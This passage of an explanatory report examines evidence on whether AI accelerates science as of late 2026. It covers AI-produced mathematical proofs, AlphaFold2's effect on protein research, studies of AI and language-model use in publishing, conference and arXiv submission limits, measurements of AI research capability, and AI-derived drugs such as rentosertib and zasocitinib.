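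A Lean check also does not cover the written explanation that comes with a proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a student who reads the written version may learn an argument that no computer has checked.

Alpöge published no written version, because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). Persiflage argued that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, that this is no longer true, and that throwing away a correct proof would help nobody. The post concludes that the work on RH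 can now begin.

That work has started quickly. Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, though he still takes thirteen steps of the argument on trust. AI can evidently help explain proofs as well as produce them, but shortening a proof does not necessarily give mathematicians an idea they can use elsewhere.

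Terence Tao (2026), one of the world's best-known mathematicians, feared that AI solutions could hold a field back. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that a mostly AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the methods people invent while trying to solve them, and an answer that nobody can follow removes the incentive to invent those methods without supplying them. It is too early to know whether this will happen. Tao later ranked the November results by how well people have "digested" them, with a readable proof about the Euler equations first and the Riemann proof last.

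The Navier–Stokes result also started a dispute about trust. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products during their own work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw that work and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. However, it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A mathematician with this concern might refuse to use such a tool even if they trusted all its proofs, so better accuracy alone would not persuade them.

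### AlphaFold2 as a natural experiment

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding a protein's shape used to take months or years of expensive experiments. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released a free public database of hundreds of thousands of protein shapes predicted by its AI system, AlphaFold2. The predictions were nearly as accurate as experiments, and the system's creators later shared a Nobel Prize.

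Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied what happened next. Their working paper, which NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) summarises, covers 2017 to 2024 and combines four data sources. The Protein Data Bank records protein structures found by experiment, and the AlphaFold database holds predicted ones. Swiss-Prot links about 570,000 proteins to the papers about them. ChEMBL records early drug experiments, in which chemists test whether a small molecule binds to a protein.

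Only about 8 per cent of the proteins in Swiss-Prot had an experimentally solved structure before AlphaFold2. The economists compared research on these proteins with research on the unsolved ones. Scientists learned little from the predictions about the shapes of solved proteins, but gained predicted shapes for unsolved ones. If AlphaFold2 affected research, work on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster than work on the solved ones after July 2021.

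As an invented example, suppose that papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 a year, or 10 per cent, and papers on unsolved ones rose from 500 to 660, or 32 per cent. Papers on unsolved proteins then gained 20 per cent relative to papers on solved ones (1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.20). Anything that affected all protein research equally, such as a larger budget or a laboratory closure during the pandemic, would cancel out.

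The release makes a good natural experiment because it was sudden, free and available to everybody at once. Scientists could not choose to receive the predictions early, as hospitals can with new software. One weakness is that proteins with solved structures already differed from those without. Scientists tend to solve the structures of important or convenient proteins first, and interest in neglected proteins might have grown anyway. Data from the years before the release can show whether research on the two groups was already diverging. Citations also support a causal effect. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold publications about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones did.

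### More biology, but no more drug experiments

Experimental structural biologists kept depositing new structures at the same rate even after AlphaFold2 could do much of their job, and their publications in leading general journals held steady. There is also little sign that they moved to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, as they probably would have if it had taken over the easy cases.

Instead they used the predictions in their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and records how they scatter. The recording lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein's shape, so the scientist usually starts from the known shape of a similar protein and adjusts it until it fits the recording. That was difficult for proteins with no similar protein of known shape. After AlphaFold2, the use of starting shapes for such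 proteins rose by 21 percentage points, and by the end of 2024 more than half of their new structures relied on an AlphaFold prediction.

The effect also reached biologists who don't determine structures. Other kinds of papers on previously unsolved proteins increased by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on solved ones, and the gap exceeded 35 per cent by 2024. This is strong evidence that the predictions changed what scientists worked on, but weaker evidence that science as a whole produced more. Suppose that scientists in the invented example switched topics but still produced 1,500 papers in total, so that papers on solved proteins fell to 940 and papers on unsolved ones rose to 560. The relative gain would still be 19 per cent. A switch could be valuable, since so many proteins had received little attention, but it would not be the acceleration Amodei forecasts.

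Early drug research showed no detectable change. Any increase in binding experiments on previously unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones, was no larger than chance could explain. Hill and Stein's explanation is that biologists have to show that a protein plays a part in a disease before a company pays for drug experiments, and knowing the protein's shape does not establish this. Drug work may still follow once enough basic research has accumulated.

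Three and a half years may also be too short for an increase to appear. A chemist has to produce the protein, design a test and run it. ChEMBL takes much of its data from published papers, which adds a delay, and companies keep many experiments secret. The increase in basic research was still growing in 2024. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a small real increase.

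These explanations overlap, since a bottleneck causes delay, but they lead to different advice. If the problem is a lack of evidence about which proteins matter in disease, even better predictions of protein shape will do little for patients, and money should go to finding that evidence. If experiments and publication just need time, nobody needs to do anything except wait. Later data could help distinguish the two. Drug experiments should increase first on proteins that biologists have linked to disease if there is a bottleneck, but eventually across unsolved proteins generally if there is only a delay.

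Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, model research productivity as the product of four numbers, one each for choosing questions, generating ideas, designing what to test and testing it. They regard AlphaFold as the main demonstration that AI can help with design. Taken literally, their formula puts no limit on the gains from improving one step, so a tenfold improvement in design alone would make research ten times as productive. AlphaFold2 cut the cost of a protein structure to almost nothing, but the relative increase in research on the affected proteins was only a little over a third. That looks more like Jones's model, though the comparison is loose because predicting a protein's shape is only part of designing a study.

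### Applying the contrast to other fields

For any other field, it helps to ask whether a computer can check the answer and how much physical work remains once it is known. Much of software engineering resembles mathematics in both respects. Chemistry and materials science are closer to structural biology, because somebody has to make the substance and measure it. Physics involves both kinds of work. A computer can check a proof that Yang–Mills theory is consistent, but only experiments can show whether the theory describes nature.

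The mathematical results came quickly, but they are a poor guide to how soon AI will benefit the public. Tao pointed out that the Navier–Stokes question has little direct physical application, because engineers already know from experience where their fluid simulations work and where they fail. An answer either way would not greatly change weather forecasts. The theorem completes the discovery stage, but nobody has yet found a use for it that would start the other stages.

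The example of AlphaFold2 could also lead us to underestimate how much newer AI will speed up research. AlphaFold2 is a tool from 2021 that performs one task, and Hill and Stein measured what happens when only that task becomes easier. The AI agents of 2026 can also read the literature on a disease, propose which proteins to study and plan the experiments. If they do this well, they could relieve the bottleneck that Hill and Stein describe, though people or robots would still have to do the laboratory work.

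The contrast also depends on what counts as a result. AlphaFold2 was as dramatic as any of the four proofs if we count only protein structures, because it supplied hundreds of thousands of structures almost overnight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has barely begun to affect what mathematicians can explain to one another and use in their next work.

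## Is science moving faster, or only publishing more?

Most fields lack a single question, like the Riemann hypothesis, whose answer everyone would notice. So to find out whether AI speeds up ordinary research, economists and sociologists mostly count papers and citations. Scientists who use AI publish far more papers and receive far more citations than those who don't. It is much less clear how much of that difference AI causes, or whether science as a whole benefits.

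### Three times as many papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. To find the papers that used AI, the team trained a language model on titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences, then ran it on all the others. Checked against human experts, the model got an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every AI paper and flagged nothing else. It flagged about 311,000 papers, or 0.75 per cent. Most of the common methods in them were older ones, such as statistical classifiers and image-recognition networks, so the study is largely about AI before ChatGPT.

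Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Physicists who used AI averaged 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who did not, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

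Part of this lead probably comes from the way the team sorted scientists. Anyone who had published an AI paper counted as a user, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If AI had no effect on output and every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using it, a scientist with 50 papers would have about a 39 per cent chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with 5 papers would have about a 5 per cent chance. With equal numbers of each, the "users" would average 45 papers and the others 22.5, so AI would appear to double output despite having no effect.

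Well-funded laboratories may also be quicker to try new tools. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, those who used AI were still ahead, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But scientists with similar early careers can later differ in money, ambition or luck, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

The same study is the main source of the worry that AI narrows science. The researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than batches of other papers. The team also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another, as happens when researchers are building a field together. These citations were 22 per cent less frequent when the earlier work was an AI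 paper. The team thinks the most likely reason is that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

These figures compare two kinds of paper and do not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by 4.63 per cent. It would be hard for fewer than one paper in a hundred to cause a change that large. Some of the clustering may also come from shared vocabulary, since abstracts that mention neural networks will look alike whatever their subject.

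*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others in the same field and year to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of ideas. This and the previous finding can both be true, though they seem to conflict. For example, a hundred teams might each be the first to apply a neural network to a different question about proteins. Every paper would then be an unusual combination, but all the teams would be working on proteins because that is where the data are.

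### Language models and preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its choice of words with the originals. They used the differences to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write, and treated the month of an author's first flagged abstract as the month that author adopted language models. They then compared adopters' output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

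Adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, relative to that of non-adopters. Adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, with increases ranging from 43.0 per cent on arXiv to 89.3 per cent on bioRxiv. Adopters in English-speaking countries with names classed as Caucasian gained 23.7 to 46.2 per cent. This pattern makes sense if the models mainly reduce the work of writing in a second language.

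Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method can produce a gain out of nothing. Imagine a detector that flags 20 per cent of papers at random. The month before an author's first flag is by definition a month without one, and authors are likeliest to escape a flag when they post little. If papers arrive at random, output in that month averages only 80 per cent of the author's normal rate. Every later month is normal, but it looks like a rise of 25 per cent, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. In general, a detector that flags a share p of papers produces a false gain of

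$$\frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

Renault and colleagues then replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent gain was about 45 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for their copy of the real detector.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the error is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They say a fair comparison needs random flags that occur as often as the detector's. Compared with those, output after a detected adoption was still about 13 per cent higher, or 20 per cent with a stricter detector. To avoid the faulty reference month, they also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. It rose by 17 to 25 per cent, though this test has no control group. A more cautious design gave an increase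 of about 7 per cent.

A rise of 7 to 25 per cent therefore looks more plausible than the original figures. AI may not have caused even that rise, as Kusumegi and colleagues say, since people may start using a language model because they have a lot to write up.

Their finding about prose does not depend on the disputed dates. The researchers scored each abstract for complexity, based on the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication by June 2024 is a crude test of quality, because good papers may still have been under review, but the agreement between the two tests is reassuring. Editors used to get some information from a well-written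 abstract, but now it may mislead them.

But language models may improve what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3 per cent more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened slightly newer papers.

### Experiments on researchers

None of these studies assigned AI to anyone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 31,020 preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. For about half of the preprints, the researchers emailed the authors a link to comments by a language model. They sent the other authors nothing. In the next month, authors who got comments posted 12.55 per cent more revised versions than those who didn't. Few authors revise in any given month, so this amounts to one extra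 revision for every 200 papers. The effect was about 20 per cent for papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, and close to zero for the rest.

The trial shows that AI comments can change what researchers do, but not that the papers got better. The control group received no email at all, so a simple reminder might have had some of the same effect. The single free set of comments also had a small, lasting effect on adoption, as authors who received it showed about 5 per cent more signs of AI in their own abstracts over the following year.

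How people use a language model may matter more than whether they use one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues on people learning to program. On average, access to a language model made no difference to what they learned. Those who asked it for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

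In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked for the withdrawal of a paper that had seemed to offer much stronger evidence, saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy. An MIT doctoral student had posted the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, in November 2024. The paper described 1,018 scientists at a large American company whose teams had received, in random order, an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more new product prototypes. Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised the work, and the press had reported it widely.

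The MIT paper was the only apparent trial that followed AI from ideas through to patents and products in a physical laboratory, so it was the best evidence that AI does more than produce extra papers. It was also the main evidence that AI helps the best scientists most, because their output had supposedly almost doubled while the weakest third gained little. The preprint studies suggest that less advantaged authors benefit more, but those studies concern writing, and discovery may be different. Without the MIT paper, the AlphaFold2 study is some of the best evidence on real laboratories, and it found more basic research but no detectable increase in early drug experiments.

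### Have output and progress come apart?

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that more papers might even do harm. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they found no sign that progress sped up to match, a mismatch they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists asked to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The share of papers behind each year's Nobel prizes that were less than 20 years old fell from about 90 per cent in 1970 to half in 2015.

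Their explanation is that a scientist can read only so many papers. When thousands more appear, readers fall back on the famous ones and overlook unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward people for publishing often, so a risky project that may yield one paper in five years is a poor career move. If so, AI that speeds up writing would add papers without helping scientists absorb them.

They expect AI to add errors too. They had earlier found mistakes in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and another group found that none of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI had led to a clinically useful tool. They also worry that accurate predictions will lead scientists to keep bad theories. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth predicted the planets' movements very well by adding more and more small corrections to their model.

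The measures of scientific progress are open to dispute. One counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and by that measure AlphaFold was not disruptive. Measures based on Nobel prizes may be skewed because the committees are taking longer to decide. Castellacci and colleagues note that economists still disagree about whether research productivity has fallen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that each measure is flawed but rely on the fact that the measures agree.

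Progress may have lagged behind publication, but that doesn't show that the extra papers held it back. The figures would look much the same if the remaining problems were harder, and in that case a machine that helps people think would be what science needed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that new fields keep opening up with easy problems of their own. That is a fair point about computer science or genetics in their early decades, but it doesn't show that overproduction slowed progress.

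AI also improves some of the research itself. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) gathers 2,507 published comparisons between AI and other methods of analysis. Compared with traditional statistics, AI gave better results but used more computing in 59.6 per cent of cases, and gave worse results while using more computing in 23.6 per cent. Compared with simulations and other heavy computing, it used less computing in about 86 per cent of cases and was also more accurate in 41 per cent. Where the researchers could quantify the reduction in computing, it averaged about 600-fold. These results may overstate AI's advantage, because people who publish such comparisons are often presenting a new AI method and can choose a weak method to compare it with. Still, a reduction of that size lets a climate scientist run hundreds of simulations with the computing that one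 used to need.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the clearest evidence that AI does more than add papers, though Tao fears that nobody will learn much from them, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar concern. For science as a whole, Castellacci and colleagues conclude that there is good evidence of gains to individuals but not of faster progress overall.

### A shortage of readers

The bottleneck is easiest to see at the places that check papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The later batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it works out what to do about AI. The limit doesn't affect people who post only one paper each.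 Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, according to *Times Higher Education*.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on volunteers' spare time rather than on how much science is being done. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The objection is strong if many of the extra papers are good, but nobody seems to have measured that. One bad sign is an audit of 2.5 million medical papers, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023.

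The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. Such authors cannot answer questions about their work, which defeats the purpose of a conference. For 2027, authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. One author of each paper must also appear in a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 and received 1,665.

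These rules ration attention by requiring authors to provide a person who understands the result, which AI cannot yet do for them. But language models seem to give the most help to researchers who write in a second language, and requiring a long talk in English restores some of their disadvantage. Kusumegi and colleagues warned that once good prose no longer helps reviewers judge a paper, they may rely on the author's reputation and university instead. Removing authors' anonymity makes that easier.

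### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research should show the largest speedup, since nearly all of it happens on computers and the researchers build the tools themselves. Reports from autumn 2026 disagree about whether it does.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model fails half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts this at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. But when Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble telling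 which findings mattered. In October, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

The three measured different things. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and AI is strongest at tasks of this kind. Epoch AI's staff marked the work by hand, as would an employer, who would have little use for a report that misses the main finding, however good the rest is. Google DeepMind measured the output of a whole laboratory, where any slow step can cancel the time saved on the others. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes. Google DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually strong score to more computing power and investment in the organisation, which suggests that slow programming had not been the laboratory's main constraint.

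A steady rate of progress is also hard to interpret. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be the reason progress has not slowed, but there is no identical laboratory working without AI to compare with Google DeepMind. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He may have seen something that the October figures did not show, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools are far better now, but people's impressions of how much faster they work still need to be checked against measured times.

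## Does AI bring new drugs to patients sooner?

By mid-November 2026, the US drug regulator, the FDA, had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, but a senior scientist at the company that discovered it objects to calling it an AI drug. Rentosertib, a pill for scarred lungs, fits the label better, but its final trial began only in September 2026.

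### The path of a drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and adjust it until it is potent, stable and reasonably safe. This version is called the candidate. Scientists test it on cells and animals, then on people in three phases of trials, and the company then applies to a regulator for approval. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) puts the whole process at up to 15 years and $2.6 billion.

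AIAIAI.FYI quotes the FDA's figures for the three phases:

| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe in large numbers of people? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

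At these rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Industry counts tend to show more failures in phase 1 and fewer in phase 3, but a similar overall success rate.

Phase 2 is usually the first test of whether acting on the target helps patients. If the target was wrong, the drug fails even if chemists designed the molecule well. Hill and Stein gave a similar reason why AlphaFold2 had no detectable effect on early drug experiments.

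Companies use AI mostly before clinical trials, to find a target, design a molecule or predict how it will behave in the body. Some also use it to find new uses for existing drugs, which avoids the design work. Recursion, an American company, licensed a drug from the Japanese company Takeda after using AI to identify it as a possible treatment for an inherited disease that fills the bowel with precancerous growths. In an early trial, the median patient's growths shrank by 43 per cent over three months, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice.

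### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs. About 5 million people have it, and they survive three or four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the rentosertib trial. Existing drugs slow the damage but can't stop it.

Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, used AI to look for a drug target and chose TNIK, a protein that nobody had linked to fibrosis before, according to one of the lead investigators. The company then used a generative model to design molecules to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the molecules had to form a hydrogen bond with a particular spot on the protein and have a water-repellent part that filled a deep pocket. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical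 models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project took about 18 months to get from target to drug candidate. The researchers then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports the first trial of rentosertib in patients. Doctors at 21 sites, all in China, randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks (Fierce Biotech, *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*). The trial mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the top dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

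A gap of 118.7 ml would be a large benefit in a disease that normally only gets worse, but the groups were tiny. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. The margins of error are therefore 87.5 and about 95.9 ml. For the difference between two separate groups, they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

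$$118.7 \pm \sqrt{87.5^2 + 95.9^2} \approx 118.7 \pm 130$$

By this rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 11 ml to a gain of nearly 250 ml, so chance could just about explain the result. Serious adverse events were also most common at the top dose, affecting 7 of 18 patients, compared with 3 of 17 on placebo. The side effects that most often made patients stop treatment were liver damage and diarrhoea.

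Twelve weeks is also a short time in this disease, and a drug that looks promising early can do worse later. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports a trial of another drug for scarred lungs. Patients on the higher dose lost lung capacity more slowly than the control group until week 10, but by week 26 they had lost more than the control group, about 158 ml compared with 64 ml.

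Insilico's phase 3 trial should settle much of this. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reported its launch in July, and the first patient took the drug in September. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, with the main results expected around October 2029. A lead investigator hopes the drug will be approved three to four years after the trial's start. The phase 2a researchers had called for a trial with patients from around the world, so regulators outside China may want more evidence.

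The rentosertib trial is fairly small for this disease. The company behind nerandomilast, a lung-fibrosis drug that the FDA approved in 2025, tested it on 1,177 patients, according to *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Even if rentosertib is approved, doctors may not prescribe it. An expert interviewed by Drug Discovery News expects the two older drugs to be hard to displace, despite their side effects and limited benefits, because they will soon be cheaper as their patents expire.

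### Zasocitinib and the "AI" label

The evidence for zasocitinib is much better. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation, and Takeda tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 30 per cent on apremilast, an older pill, and 11 to 13 per cent on placebo.

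Takeda then compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a rival drug that blocks the same protein. Skin cleared completely in 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). In the phase 3 programme, serious side effects occurred in 3 per cent of patients on zasocitinib and less than 1 per cent on placebo (AJMC, 2026). The FDA is giving the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). The European regulator is also reviewing it.

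Machine learning played only a part in the discovery of zasocitinib, though many headlines will probably call it the first AI drug if the FDA approves it. Nimbus Therapeutics, the American company that discovered it, used machine learning to help assess more than 13,000 compounds. But much of the design relied on free energy perturbation, a physics-based simulation that calculates how much more or less tightly a molecule will bind if chemists change a few of its atoms. *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, from Schrödinger, the company that supplied the software, calls this the method's first large-scale use in drug discovery and also credits "physics-based technologies". AI also didn't find the drug's target, which scientists had already validated. In an interview with PharmaVoice, Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, rejected the phrase "first AI-approved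 drug" for a compound that the company had found in 2020.

The term has no agreed definition. Charlotte Deane, a professor at Oxford, says so in an article reposted by Human Progress, and adds that people have done much of the work on every example so far. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) criticizes the label for grouping companies that build AI models with companies, such as Nimbus, that use many methods to make drugs. Patents complicate the definition further, because American law allows only humans to be named as inventors. Insilico says that AI identified rentosertib's target and designed its structure, but the law firm Steptoe points out that the company's two patents on the drug name only human inventors.

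The date of the first AI drug approval depends on which drugs count as AI drugs. If zasocitinib counts, the first approval would probably come in 2027. Under a stricter definition, it would come at least a couple of years later, since a third candidate, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI, should have phase 3 results in late 2028 or early 2029.

Zasocitinib is a poor example of speed under either definition. According to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, the modelling began around 2016. A decision in March 2027 would come about eleven years after that, and about seven years after the compound was discovered.

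### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

The most quoted figures come from a 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG, which found at least 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials. IntuitionLabs reports that, among those with results, 80 to 90 per cent succeeded in phase 1 and about 40 per cent in phase 2. The phase 1 rate looks better than the FDA's usual 70 per cent, and the phase 2 rate is close to normal.

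However, very few drugs had results. BCG counted 21 successes out of 24 in phase 1, and 4 out of 10 in phase 2. The true phase 2 success rate could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, so AI might have made success twice as likely or much less likely. The range for phase 1 is 68 to 97 per cent, which just includes the FDA's figure.

If the phase 1 advantage is real, it may be because AI helps chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or poorly absorbed, problems that phase 1 would detect. With that advantage and the same success rates in later phases, about 8 of every 100 drugs would get through all three phases instead of 6. But the extra drugs that pass phase 1 may fail in phase 2, because a safe molecule can still act on the wrong target. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the choice of project. Companies that want to prove their AI works may pick well-understood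 targets, and drugs for those targets are more likely to succeed whoever designs them.

Several prominent candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past phase 1. Recursion dropped some projects in 2025 after disappointing results for a drug against malformed blood vessels in the brain and a setback with another for an inherited tumour disease. Such failures are normal for the industry and don't show that AI makes worse drugs. Insilico's own researchers wrote in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as others.

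### Speed and yield

AI could improve the speed of drug development (how soon a successful drug reaches patients) without improving its yield (the share of candidates that succeed), or the reverse. Suppose a drug industry starts 100 projects a year. Each takes 12 years, 5 before trials and 7 in trials and review, and 6 of the 100 win approval. If AI halves the first 5 years, the total falls to 9.5 years, but there are still 6 approvals a year. If AI instead doubles the share of candidates that win approval, there are 12 approvals a year, but each drug still takes 12 years.

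The table counts approvals from projects started from now on, assuming that they start at a steady rate:

| Years from now | Without AI | Faster discovery | Doubled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 15 | 18 | 33 | 36 |
| 20 | 48 | 63 | 96 |
| 30 | 108 | 123 | 216 |

Of the two, only faster discovery produces any new drugs within ten years, but it gives a one-time gain of 15 approvals. Doubling the yield overtakes it before year 15. A better yield could help sooner than the table shows if companies used AI to choose among candidates they already have.

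So far, the evidence suggests that AI speeds up drug development before clinical trials. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico says it reached a drug candidate in 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by conventional methods. But this is the company's own comparison, and successful projects attract more attention than ones that stall. Nobody has yet shown that AI improves yield.

Cheap, fast discovery could still lead to more approvals if companies used it to test more candidates. The companies would then need to run more trials and recruit more patients.

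### Can AI shorten the trials?

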